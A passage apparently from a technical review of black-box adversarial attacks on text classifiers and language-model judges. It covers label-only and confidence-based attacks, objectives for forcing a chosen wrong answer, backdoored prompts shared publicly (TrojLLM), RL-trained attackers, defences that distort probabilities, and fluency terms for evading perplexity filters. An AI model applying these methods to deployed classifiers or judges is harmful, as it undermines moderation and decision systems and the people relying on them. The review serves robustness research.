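| Short film reviews | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% | 13.7% (11.4%) |
| | 100 | 93.6% | 12.4% | 16.2% | 51.9% (13.9%) |
| | 150 | 94.6% | 12.1% | 14.4% | 73.2% (14.9%) |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% | 16.1% (6.3%) |
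| | 200 | 86.0% | 13.7% | 18.1% | 36.2% (10.2%) |
| | 300 | 87.7% | 12.7% | 14.9% | 55.9% (14.4%) |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% | 32.2% (7.7%) |
| | 400 | 99.4% | 7.3% | 13.7% | 63.0% (8.0%) |
| | 600 | 99.6% | 6.6% | 11.3% | 80.1% (8.3%) |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% | 40.3% (3.1%) |
| | 700 | 88.8% | 3.9% | 10.0% | 66.0% (4.5%) |
| | 1,000 | 93.3% | 3.7% | 8.8% | 75.0% (5.4%) |

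All five label-only attacks have the same success rate in each row, apparently because they create the starting text the same way. That rate therefore measures how often random replacement flips the label within the limit. The search that follows only makes the edit smaller, and LBA does this much faster than the others. On Yelp, LBA changed fewer words with 200 queries than any of the others did with 600.

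TextFooler's lower success rates don't show that access to probabilities hurts an attack. TextFooler starts from the original text and first uses about one query per word to rank the words, which takes roughly 150 of the first 200 queries on an average Yelp review. The label-only attacks can change as many words as they need to flip the label. A fairer comparison comes from an LSTM on Yelp with a limit of 600 queries, where TextFooler flipped 96.8% of the reviews and changed 5.3% of the words, while LBA flipped 99.8% and changed 5.0%. But LBA keeps reducing the number of changed words until its query budget runs out, whereas TextFooler stops at the first flip. TextFooler also uses probabilities much less effectively than the Bayesian search of Lee and colleagues, so matching its results doesn't show that labels are as useful as probabilities.

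Some of these successes may not be real classifier errors. When ten volunteers labelled 50 of LBA's altered texts from each of two datasets, they agreed with the original label 90.6% of the time on IMDB but only 70.4% on the short reviews. Replacing two or three words in a 20-word sentence can easily change or obscure its sentiment.

Differences in edit size also make success rates from separate papers nearly impossible to compare. Both groups tested LeapAttack, a label-only attack, against BERT on the Yelp dataset. It succeeded on 6.1% of texts with a limit of 100 queries in the experiments of Liang and colleagues, and on 97.1% with a limit of 200 in those of Guo and colleagues. But the successful attacks changed 2.6% of the words in the first set of experiments and 23.0% in the second, and Liang and colleagues capped the edit size in their own attack. Most of the gap probably comes from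 the permitted edits, but plotting the two results as one budget curve would make it all look like an effect of the extra 100 queries.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Formento and colleagues tried to estimate class probabilities from chat models that return only text. Their attack prompts the model for several guesses at the label, then for its confidence in each guess on a five-step verbal scale. It combines the replies into a probability estimate for each class and keeps a synonym swap if it lowers the estimate for the current class.

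Against Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, this attack flipped 19.7% of short film reviews, compared with 9.7% for SSPAttack. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some reasoning, the rates were 45.7% and 29.7%. Successful attacks on the reviews took 26 queries on average, while SSPAttack's took 83.

The saving in queries on the reviews nearly disappears when failed attacks are included. Dividing the average number of queries over all attacks by the success rate gives about 111 queries per flipped review with elicited confidence and 114 with SSPAttack. On StrategyQA the figures are 19 and 27, so elicited confidence keeps an advantage. The two attacks also search in opposite directions, one from the original text and the other from a heavily changed version, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

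One variant kept the search but asked for only one guess and one number between 0 and 1, which gives a coarser signal. The attack success rate fell from 19.7% to 16.7% on the reviews and from 45.7% to 25.9% on StrategyQA. This is reasonable evidence that finer feedback helps the search find more adversarial texts, although the size of the benefit depends on the task.

### When the target's probability reads zero

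Typed decision models return probabilities by design, but often round them to two decimals, so any value below 0.005 appears as 0.00. An attacker therefore sees no change when an edit raises the target's probability from 0.0001 to 0.004, a 40-fold increase.

Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *JevBreak*, designed an objective for this situation. Their attack appends text to the material that the model judges and tries to obtain one chosen wrong answer. With $\ell$ for the highest probability among the other answers and $H=-\sum_a p_a\ln p_a$ for the entropy, which is larger when the probabilities are more evenly spread, the score is

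$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}-20+(1-\ell)+\lambda H & \text{if } p_t<0.01\\[4pt] \ln\dfrac{p_t}{\ell} & \text{if } p_t\ge 0.01\end{cases}$$

While the target is invisible, the search favors edits that lower the leading answer's probability and spread out the probabilities. Once the target's probability reaches 0.01, the search uses the logarithmic margin instead. The constant −20 places every candidate with a visible target above every candidate without one. The table scores four invented replies with $\lambda=1$. For the plain logarithmic margin, it replaces zero probabilities with the paper's floor of 0.005.

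| Reply | Leading answer | Other answers | Target | Entropy | Log margin | Two-stage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.93 | 0.07, 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | −5.23 | −19.68 |
| Q | 0.71 | 0.29, 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | −4.96 | −19.11 |
| R | 0.71 | 0.15, 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.80 | −4.96 | −18.91 |
| S | 0.95 | 0.04, 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −4.55 | −4.55 |

Cross-entropy can't separate P, Q and R, because all three report the same target probability. Birur and colleagues write that the margin is also identical for every candidate at this point. By their formula, that is true only if the leading probability also stays the same, but it differs between P and Q, so the margin ranks Q above P. Only entropy ranks R above Q. This ranking is a weak clue, because in both Q and R the probability that the leading answer lost went to other wrong answers and none of it visibly reached the target.

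Across seven models, the attack forced a particular wrong answer in 31.6% to 99.4% of attempts. Successful attacks took a median of 17 to 72 queries, depending on the model, with a limit of 256. An attack counted as successful only if it worked again on a fresh query. Fixed texts sent without any search had succeeded 6% to 33% of the time on average, but the full attack also tailors its text to each case and makes many more attempts, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to feedback. Birur and colleagues didn't run a label-only search with the same budget.

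One comparison separated cases where the probabilities started out uninformative, with the target below 0.01 and another answer at 0.99 or more, from the remaining cases. Attacks succeeded in 26% of the uninformative cases and 62% of the others on one version of Jev, and in 11% and 60% on a small open model. On OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, the rates were nearly equal (89% and 88%). The model is also most confident in the uninformative cases, and confident decisions may be harder to flip, so the gaps are probably larger than the effect of the missing signal alone.

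### Hiding, rounding or distorting the probabilities

The nearest test of a service that returns only labels is another experiment by Birur and colleagues, who attacked gpt-6-luna through a chat interface that gives no probabilities. They sent each candidate nine times and used the share of each answer to estimate its probability. Success fell from 88.2% with returned probabilities to 76.5% with these estimates, and the cost per success rose about sevenfold, from $0.0067 to $0.0478. The interfaces also differed in their prompts, in whether the model saw the option names, and in how it produced its answers, so hiding the probabilities may account for only part of the drop.

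Rounding seems to have an even weaker effect. Jev and gpt-6-luna both report probabilities to two decimals, but the attack succeeded on 31.6% of attempts against the newer Jev version and 88.2% against gpt-6-luna. The success rate against clef, which reports four decimals, was between these at 69.1%. Precision evidently doesn't explain the differences between these models, although measuring its effect would require testing one model at several precisions. Rounding should matter even less in a universal search, because an average over 32 texts changes in steps of about 0.0003 even when each probability has only two decimals, unless most of the 32 probabilities are reported as 0.00.

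A service can also add random noise to its probabilities, but an attacker can average it out by repeating queries. Averaging 16 queries reduces the noise's standard deviation from 0.04 to 0.01, so the defence increases the number of queries each comparison needs but does not remove the signal. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) make this objection to earlier defences in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. Their defence changes the probabilities in a fixed way that misdirects the search, while preserving the top class and limiting the total distortion. They report lower attack success on image classifiers with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

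Such distortions should be tested against an attacker who knows about them. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) tested an older defence that sometimes makes the reported margin move in the opposite direction from the real one. They had the attack switch between lowering and raising the reported value whenever it stalled, and the image classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. Their own defence breaks the relation between real and reported margins into short, disconnected pieces, and they report that it holds up better against the same tactic. These results are for images, which an attacker can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so the numbers may not carry over to word swaps.

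As Fu and colleagues point out, changing the scores without changing the label has no effect on label-only attacks. Such a defence can at most push attackers towards methods like LBA, which still flip most texts if large edits are acceptable. It also has a downside for honest users, because many services need usable probabilities to accept confident answers automatically and send doubtful ones to a person. Formento and colleagues doubt for similar reasons that developers should stop chat models from stating their confidence. They suggest watching for users who send many slightly altered copies of one text. Developers who hide or distort the probabilities can still measure robustness properly by running the attack on the original values, much as Raina and colleagues did with their overconfident classifier.

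## Experiments with reinforcement learning as the search method

The searches described so far store their progress as a list of promising texts or triggers. Reinforcement learning instead stores it in a second model, called the policy, which proposes candidates. The program adjusts the policy according to how well those candidates work. What the policy learns can carry over to texts not used in training, but training it also takes queries, which papers usually leave out of their query counts.

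### A trigger as a sequence of choices

A policy writes a trigger one token at a time. The state is the part of the trigger written so far, and the policy assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program doesn't query the victim until the trigger is complete. It then adds the trigger to a batch of texts, queries the victim on each, and combines the outputs into a single reward, such as the average margin.

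Write $\pi_\theta(t)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ produces the trigger $t$, and $r(t)$ for the reward. The gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\sum_t r(t)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(t)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big]$$

The second step uses the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ and the fact that the trigger's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The REINFORCE algorithm estimates the right-hand side by averaging over sampled triggers. The victim affects only $r(t)$, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's weights or gradients.

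Suppose the vocabulary has three words, A, B and C, and the trigger has two positions. At each position, the policy holds one score per word. All scores start at 0, so each word has a probability of 1/3. The policy samples "B C", which gets an average margin of −0.30. The other triggers in the batch average −0.60, so "B C" is 0.30 better.

The log-probability of a chosen word changes at a rate of $1-1/3=2/3$ with its own score and $-1/3$ with each of the other two. With a learning rate of 2, the program multiplies these rates by $2\times0.30=0.6$. The chosen word's score rises to 0.4 and the other two scores fall to −0.2, so the chosen word's probability rises from 0.33 to 0.48. Both positions get the same update, so the probability of the whole trigger rises from 0.11 to 0.23.

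Subtracting the average reward of the other triggers, known as a baseline, leaves the expected update unchanged but makes it much less noisy. Without a baseline, the program would have used the raw reward of −0.30 and cut the probability of its best trigger to 0.05. Later samples of worse triggers would eventually correct this because they get larger penalties, but each sample takes queries.

The update also gives equal credit to a word that helped and the word next to it. If a trigger contains words B and C and only B raised the margin, C still gains as much probability as B until the policy samples B with other words. A greedy search avoids this problem by changing one position at a time.

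### From label rewards to prompt search

In an early application to text classifiers, *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) trained a policy with REINFORCE using only the victim's output labels. The reward was +1 if the victim returned the label they wanted and −1 otherwise. They wanted to make the classifier perform a different task rather than make errors on its original one. In *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019) used reinforcement learning for attacks that rewrite a text with paraphrases and misspellings. They first trained the rewriting model on 5 million pairs of texts, then rewarded it for lowering the true class's probability, preserving the meaning and making small changes. Before reinforcement learning, its rewrites reduced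 a film-review classifier's accuracy by 38% in relative terms. Afterwards, they reduced it by 79%, from 89.95% to 18.5%. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a policy to write short prompts token by token to make prompt-based classifiers more accurate.

RLPrompt's policy is a small language model with frozen weights and one small trainable network inserted into it. Deng and colleagues trained it with soft Q-learning, which often outperformed ordinary policy gradients in their preliminary tests. They warn that if the reward is just the probability of the correct label, the policy may find prompts that push the victim model towards one class regardless of the input. To prevent this, they reward the correct label's margin instead and multiply positive margins by a larger factor than negative ones. A universal trigger is meant to cause almost exactly the outcome they wanted to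 avoid, so an attacker could reuse their method by changing which class earns the reward.

### TrojLLM: find the prompt first, then the trigger

*TrojLLM* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to attack a prompt-based classifier that the attacker can query but not inspect. The attacker has 16 labelled examples per class and searches in three stages, first finding a short prompt that classifies accurately, then finding a universal trigger while keeping that prompt fixed, and finally adding tokens to the prompt that make the trigger more effective. The last stage requires the attacker to get other people to use the altered prompt, for instance by publishing it on a prompt-sharing site. Only the second stage is a trigger attack on a classifier that the attacker hasn't tampered with.

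With $m$ for the margin of the attacker's class on one text, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}200\,m & \text{if } m>0\\ 180\,m & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the program adds it up over the training texts. The larger factor is supposed to favour actual flips, but it does so only weakly. A margin of −0.01 earns −1.8 and a margin of +0.01 earns +2, so crossing the threshold makes almost no difference. Suppose one trigger gives margins of 0.90 and −0.30 on two texts, and another gives 0.05 on both. The first earns 180 − 54 = 126 and the second only 20, although the second flips both texts and the first flips one.

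Xue and colleagues compared several ways of dividing up the search. These results are for RoBERTa-large, a language model similar to BERT, on SST-2 (film reviews, two classes) and AG News (four topics). Accuracy is measured on texts without the trigger.

| Search | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 success | AG News accuracy | AG News success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and trigger together | 76.1% | 52.9% | 58.3% | 27.4% |
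| Prompt only, with a fixed rare word as trigger | 47.3% | 98.1% | 26.1% | 93.9% |
| Prompt first, then trigger | 91.9% | 93.7% | 80.4% | 94.2% |
| The same, plus extra prompt tokens | 93.7% | 96.7% | 82.9% | 98.6% |

According to the paper's text, the joint search reached nearly 100% attack success on SST-2 at the expense of accuracy, which was about 50%. But in the results, that description fits the prompt-only search, and the joint search succeeded only 52.9% of the time. The prompt-only figures are also misleading, because accuracy is close to chance on both tasks. A classifier that gave every text the attacker's label would have the same accuracy and a "success rate" of 100% without any trigger.

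Searching for the prompt first and then the trigger clearly helped. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a two-token prompt and a one-token trigger have 125 trillion possible combinations. Searching in two stages reduces this to 2.5 billion prompts and then 50,000 triggers. The two goals also stop interfering with each other, since a trigger can't change the accuracy on texts that don't contain it.

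Xue and colleagues compare TrojLLM with attacks from other papers, but not with exhaustive, random or evolutionary search over the same triggers, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning was a good way to search. They used one-token triggers on SST-2, so the trigger stage had no sequence of choices to learn. Testing all 50,000 tokens on 32 texts would take 1.6 million queries and would be certain to find the best trigger.

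Several of the one-word triggers it lists for SST-2 are also words of praise, including the one for RoBERTa-large. Adding praise to a negative review may really change its sentiment, so AG News gives better evidence. There Xue and colleagues varied the trigger's length against RoBERTa-large:

| Trigger length | Success, prompt unchanged | Success, two extra prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 40.8% | 61.3% |
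| 2 tokens | 70.3% | 94.4% |
| 3 tokens | 94.2% | 98.6% |
| 4 tokens | 97.3% | 98.8% |

Each extra token multiplies the number of possible triggers by about 50,000. Success still rose each time, so the search evidently handled the larger space. But the paper doesn't report how many queries were used in training, and longer triggers may have needed many more.

TrojLLM also works when the victim returns only labels. The program assigns a probability of 1 to the class the victim returns and 0 to every other class, so the reward for each text is either +200 or −180, and the total depends only on the number of flips. On SST-2, average success over four victims was 94.9% when they returned probabilities and 93.7% when they returned only labels. Average accuracy without the trigger was 90.3% with probabilities and 89.2% with labels only. The last figure is the average of the four listed results,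 though the paper's text gives 88.6%. All these figures include the extra prompt tokens.

A gap of about one point is plausible for a universal search, because the number of flips over many texts already gives a graded signal. The comparison includes the final results of the two searches but not the number of queries each used, so it isn't evidence that labels are as useful per query.

### How much does training the attacker add?

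Measuring the effect of reinforcement learning itself requires running the same attack with a trained and an untrained policy. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for attacks that edit individual texts. Its policy is a BERT model that proposes replacement tokens, with about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters trainable. During training, the program replaces tokens at random positions and rewards the policy when the probability of the true class falls. During an attack, it ranks the tokens by the effect of deleting each one, then tries up to 40 of the policy's suggestions for each of the top three.

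The attacks targeted BERT classifiers for SNLI and MNLI. Both datasets are for the same task, and MNLI has two test sets, one of which matches its training data in genre.

| Dataset | Post-attack accuracy, trained | Queries | Post-attack accuracy, untrained | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.03% | 13 | 5.73% | 18 |
| MNLI, matched | 0.90% | 15 | 3.00% | 14 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.80% | 16 | 2.10% | 32 |

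Training lowered post-attack accuracy on all three, but the untrained attacker was already very strong. If the SNLI classifier started at about 90% accuracy, which is typical for BERT, training raised the attack success rate from roughly 94% to 98%. TextFooler reduced SNLI accuracy to 4.0% with 60 queries, and even the untrained attacker came close to that result with less than a third as many queries.

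Training the policy mattered much more in the attack from *Modeling Adversarial Attack on Pre-trained Language Models as Sequential Decision Making* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). The policy chooses which word to replace next, and the program then picks the best of up to 50 synonyms. On IMDB, the attack flipped the classifier's label on 89.3% of reviews with a trained policy and 56.1% with a randomly initialised one. On AG News, the figures were 53.2% and 38.3%.

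The two papers' results probably differ because of what their attackers can do without training. Chen and colleagues' untrained attacker still ranks the words with queries, and BERT has already learned to suggest plausible replacements. In Fang and colleagues' attack, only the policy chooses the next word, so without training the choice is arbitrary. Policies trained on other datasets also improved Fang and colleagues' attack. One trained on short film reviews flipped 88.2% of the IMDB reviews, and one trained on news flipped 59.2%, barely more than the random policy. Much of what the policy learned was therefore specific to the type of text.

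The very low accuracies that Chen and colleagues report may partly reflect edits that changed a text's correct label. A single word can turn an entailed sentence into a contradicted one, and their final configuration gave no weight to the reward term for similarity of meaning. They instead limited the edits to three tokens, and acknowledge that the attack does not explicitly constrain grammar.

### Three rewards that turn out to be similar

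Chen and colleagues also tested three versions of the reward. When an edit lowers the true class's probability from $p$ to $p'$, version A gives the drop, $p-p'$, as the reward. Version B passes the drop through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Version C multiplies the drop by $p$. The table shows the reward each version gives for three invented edits.

| True-class probability | A: drop | B: sigmoid of drop | C: drop weighted by $p$ |
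|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 0.55 to 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.49 | −0.05 |

Only the second edit flips the label, but A and B give both edits the same score, and C gives the second a lower one. C is meant to emphasise texts on which the victim classifier was confident, so it favours progress on harder texts over some immediate flips.

Every edit gets a positive reward under B, including the harmful third one, although the paper describes B as penalising edits that raise the victim's confidence. Because the training formula also has no baseline, the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it sampled, and only the difference between 0.59 and 0.49 guides it. A drop in confidence can only lie between −1 and 1, where the sigmoid is nearly a straight line from 0.27 to 0.73. B is therefore roughly A/4 plus a constant, with more noise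 and little new information.

Chen and colleagues tried 99 settings, combining the three rewards with 11 weights for similarity of meaning and three limits on the number of edited tokens, and found that no setting was consistently best. They ran this grid on the paper's other task, the safety behaviour of chat models, rather than on the classifiers. The grid also had little power to detect differences, because each setting was scored on 50 prompts. This gave each score a sampling error of about 6 percentage points, larger than the standard deviation of 3.5 points across settings. For the classifiers, they report only that tuning brought no notable improvement.

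### XARELLO: adaptation before the attack

*Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) presents XARELLO, an attack designed for a persistent attacker, such as an organisation that posts misinformation on the same platform for months. XARELLO first trains against the victim classifier using one set of texts, then attacks it with another set without learning further.

XARELLO uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of every possible edit instead of assigning it a probability. Each token has 20 possible replacements. An edit earns a reward of 1 if it flips the label, and otherwise earns the change it causes in the victim's score. The program trains the estimate towards

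$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;r+0.5\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $s$ is the current text, $a$ the edit, and $s'$ the resulting text. Suppose one edit lowers the score of the original class by 0.30 but leads nowhere, while another lowers it by 0.10 and makes it possible to flip the label with the next edit. The first is worth 0.30 and the second $0.10+0.5\times1=0.60$. A greedy search would take the first edit, but a well-trained Q-network takes the second, so this method can in principle escape the traps that stop greedy search.

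The network scores all possible edits in one pass without querying the victim, so the attack needs only one query per edit it makes. The attack can use up to 200 queries on short texts and 1,000 on long ones. The table gives results for BERT classifiers on four misinformation tasks. "Flipped" is the share of all texts whose predicted label the attack changed. BERT-ATTACK is an older method that tries replacements suggested by a language model and doesn't adapt to the victim.

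| Task | Flipped without adaptation (queries) | Flipped with adaptation (queries) | BERT-ATTACK (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 86.2% (74.1) | 99.5% (7.4) | 77.0% (146.7) |
| Propaganda | 76.9% (89.8) | 96.2% (30.2) | 69.7% (80.2) |
| Rumours | 33.3% (763.5) | 43.6% (631.7) | 43.9% (774.3) |
| Biased news | 56.0% (599.8) | 58.3% (564.4) | 96.5% (648.4) |

On fact-checking, adapting XARELLO cut the number of queries by a factor of ten and flipped more texts. The comparison isolates the effect of adaptation because the unadapted version runs the same attack with an untrained network. Using the study's larger classifier, the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma, gave no protection, since XARELLO flipped 99.5% of its fact-checking answers with an average of 7.3 queries.

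Adaptation barely helped on biased news, where articles often fill the 512-token window and offer about 10,000 possible edits. During adaptation, XARELLO could make only five edits before the text was reset. That is rarely enough to change the classifier's decision on a long article, so XARELLO hardly ever received the full reward and had little to learn from.

Some of these flips may not be errors. Przybyła and colleagues examined 67 successful attacks on the propaganda classifier and found many misspellings and non-words, but also replacements of emotionally loaded words with neutral ones. A sentence without its loaded language may no longer be propaganda, in which case the classifier's new answer is right.

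### When do the training queries pay off?

The figure of 7.4 queries leaves out the practice. If training takes $Q$ queries, and an attack takes $q_0$ queries per text without training and $q_1$ with it, training pays for itself after

$$M=\frac{Q}{q_0-q_1}$$

texts. XARELLO's settings give bounds on $Q$. For fact-checking, the program went through 3,200 practice texts 20 times, with five attempts at each text and one to five edits per attempt. That makes between 320,000 and 1.6 million queries. The saving is 66.7 queries per text, so adaptation pays off after about 4,800 to 24,000 texts.

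| Task (BERT victim) | Training queries | Saving per text | Texts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 320,000 to 1.6 million | 66.7 | 4,800 to 24,000 |
| Propaganda | 292,000 to 1.46 million | 59.6 | 4,900 to 24,500 |
| Rumours | 167,000 to 835,000 | 131.8 | 1,300 to 6,300 |
| Biased news | 320,000 to 1.6 million | 35.4 | 9,000 to 45,000 |

The upper bounds are more realistic for rumours and biased news, because most practice attempts there probably used all five edits. Checking progress on separate texts after each round adds more queries. However, the calculation leaves out the extra texts that adaptation flips. Counting queries per flipped text lowers the fact-checking range to about 4,100–20,400.

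The experiment attacked 405 fact-checking texts. Adaptation saved about 27,000 queries on them, between 2% and 8% of the queries used for practice beforehand. Practice would make sense for an attacker who posts tens of thousands of texts, provided that the platform doesn't replace its classifier first. Przybyła and colleagues note that the value of this experience depends on how often platforms update their models.

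Chen and colleagues exclude training queries from their counts because they train against inexpensive offline models. This is reasonable for a developer who owns the classifier or an attacker with a good copy of it. Their trained attacker saved 5 queries per text on SNLI and 16 on mismatched MNLI, but used one more per text on matched MNLI. If training took only 10,000 queries, the attacker would need to process 2,000 SNLI texts to save that many. On matched MNLI it would never make up for its training queries, although it would still flip the classifier's label on more texts.

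Training can reduce the total number of queries much sooner when the policy replaces a query-heavy part of the attack. Fang and colleagues trained for 200 episodes. If an episode makes ten edits and scores 50 synonyms for each, training takes about 100,000 queries. The policy then chooses words without querying the victim, which saves the roughly 200 queries needed to rank word importance in an IMDB review. On these assumptions, the savings equal the training queries after about 500 reviews, fewer than the 1,000 texts they attacked per dataset. With longer training episodes, this would take more reviews.

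An attacker may also be able to search on one model and attack another, in which case a query limit on the victim hardly matters. Xue and colleagues transferred triggers and altered prompts between versions of RoBERTa. Attack success stayed at about 98% to 99% when they transferred from the base model to the large one, and fell from 96.7% to 91.9% from the large model to a compact one.

### Few papers plot success during training

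None of these attack papers includes a curve of attack success against training queries, which would show directly how much budget reinforcement learning needs. Most report results only for the finished attacker.

Przybyła and colleagues plot the average number of edits that XARELLO needs over five attempts at a text after each round of training. This number ranges from 5, when every attempt succeeds with its first edit, to 25, when every attempt uses all five edits. All the curves start near 25 and fall, much faster for fact-checking and propaganda than for the tasks with longer texts. Performance on held-out texts improves about as fast, so the network learned general weaknesses of the victim classifier rather than just memorising edits. The gains slow down towards the twentieth round, and preliminary runs of 50 rounds suggested that further training would lead to overfitting. The whole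 process took between 18 and 42 hours on one GPU.

An appendix to TrojLLM plots accuracy and attack success across the search stages but doesn't count queries, so its curves can't be compared with those of other searches. Deng and colleagues plot test accuracy against training steps for RLPrompt, a related result that doesn't measure attack success. Their plot shows the best and worst of five runs, which is useful because reinforcement learning can give quite different results with the same budget. Fang and colleagues list possible instability among the limitations of their attack.

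### Defenders recover planted triggers

Defenders can use the same kind of search to find triggers that an attacker has planted. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds texts with a trigger and a false label to the training data, so that the trained classifier responds to the trigger. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, March 2026) describes a defence that reconstructs the trigger and then trains the classifier to ignore it.

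The defence first identifies the attacker's target label by looking for training texts on which the classifier's confidence changes unusually fast. A large language model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, then processes texts with that label and proposes a possible trigger. It adds this trigger to clean texts from other classes and revises it based on the classifier's outputs. Finally, the defender retrains the classifier on correctly labelled texts that contain the recovered trigger.

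Zhang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but it changes only the language model's prompt, not its weights. The printed formula also has the wrong sign. It maximises the loss for the attacker's label, which would reward failed guesses.

Across four types of backdoor and three datasets, the defence cut average attack success by 79 points, from 93.3% to 14.3%, although the abstract gives the reduction as 76.2%. Average accuracy on clean texts fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. In one case on SST-2, it fell from 90.6% to 70.3%.

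On one dataset, removing the feedback raised attack success by 8 points for rare-word triggers and by 71 points for triggers that consist of a sentence structure. A language model can often spot an odd word by reading the poisoned texts, but a grammatical pattern is harder to identify without testing guesses on the classifier. In the paper's example with a rare word, the search needed three rounds. That number is not a good guide to how long an attacker would need to find a trigger in a clean classifier, because the attacker would have no poisoned examples to start from.

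## Ablations that add a language-model probability term

Odd words can also reveal a trigger in user-submitted text. A search that optimizes only for the victim's errors tends to return unrelated words, word fragments or leftover web-page code. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) found that the words in one trigger from Wallace and colleagues had an average frequency of 14 in the training data, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary film reviews.

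A more general check uses perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Xu and colleagues tested a filter that deletes every word whose removal lowers the text's perplexity. The filter cut the success rate of their best five-token triggers from 62.6% to 14.4% on film reviews and from 51.1% to 17.9% on hate speech. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 2.5 and 5.0 percentage points, respectively.

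Attackers can add a fluency term to the search objective to favor triggers with high probability under a language model. An ablation reruns the search without this term to measure its effect on attack success.

### What the weight does

The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(t)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}}(t)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much fluency counts. In this invented example, the attack loss is the cross-entropy for the attacker's class, and the fluency loss is the average negative log-probability of the trigger's tokens.

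| Trigger | Target probability | Attack loss | Fluency loss | Total, $\alpha=0$ | Total, $\alpha=0.1$ | Total, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0.74 | 0.30 | 11 | **0.30** | 1.40 | 5.80 |
| Clumsy phrase | 0.55 | 0.60 | 7 | 0.60 | **1.30** | 4.10 |
| Fluent phrase | 0.20 | 1.60 | 4 | 1.60 | 2.00 | **3.60** |

The clumsy phrase scores higher than the gibberish once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.075, and the fluent phrase scores highest once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.33. With two classes, the fluent phrase no longer flips the label, so a large weight can select a trigger that fails.

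If the search were exact, adding the fluency term could never improve the attack loss. Let $t_0$ be the trigger with the lowest attack loss and $t_\alpha$ the one with the lowest combined loss. Then $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(t_0)\le\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(t_\alpha)$ by the definition of $t_0$. So if the term raises success in an experiment, either the search without it missed better triggers, or the experimenters measured success on different texts or models from those used in the search. Chance can also produce this result when each setting is run only once.

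The form of the attack loss also matters, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class, even after the label has flipped. Suppose one altered text gives the wrong class a probability of 0.60 and has a fluency loss of 4, while another gives it 0.99 and has a fluency loss of 7. At $\alpha=0.1$, the second text has the lower total loss (0.71 against 0.91), although the first is more fluent and also flips the label. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a margin between logits that drops to zero once the label flips, leaving only the fluency loss to minimize.

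TextGrad edits individual texts using the victim's gradients. On short film reviews, it flipped 93.5% of a BERT classifier's correct answers, with an average perplexity of 266. A greedy search that drew substitutes the same way flipped 87.8%, with a perplexity of 428. The two attacks differ in search method as well as objective, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the fluency term. Success also rose with the number of iterations.

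In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) switched off the language-model probability term and kept everything else fixed. The altered news texts filled up with non-words, but they show this only through examples, without success rates. They do report numbers for another term in their objective, which rewards similarity to the original text. When they gave that term more weight, the attack needed more queries to reduce other classifiers to a given accuracy.

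### LinkPrompt and its baseline

LinkPrompt, a 2024 attack on prompt-based classifiers, has the most detailed ablation of the weight. It extends AToP, a search by Xu and colleagues for triggers that stop a public language model from predicting a hidden word. LinkPrompt adds a loss for how naturally the trigger's own tokens go together. The loss does not measure whether the trigger fits the surrounding text, which would be hard for a universal trigger. Setting the loss's weight, $\alpha$, to 0 gives the AToP baseline.

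Both attacks run a gradient-guided beam search on the language model RoBERTa-large with 512 Wikipedia passages. The settings don't include a number of steps, but one pass through the passages in batches of 16 would take 32 steps. In the published procedure for AToP, each step goes through the trigger's positions and, at each one, tries five replacements for each of the five triggers it has kept. Scoring the 25 new triggers and the five kept ones on 16 passages takes 480 model runs per position. Over 32 steps, a three-token trigger takes about 46,000 runs and a seven-token trigger about 108,000, so longer triggers also get a longer search.

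The six test datasets cover news topics, two kinds of film review, hate speech, fake news and fake reviews. For five-token triggers on RoBERTa-large, LinkPrompt reports that some positive $\alpha$ beats the baseline on every dataset. The best settings exceed 70% success on all six and come close to 100% on news topics and both film-review datasets.

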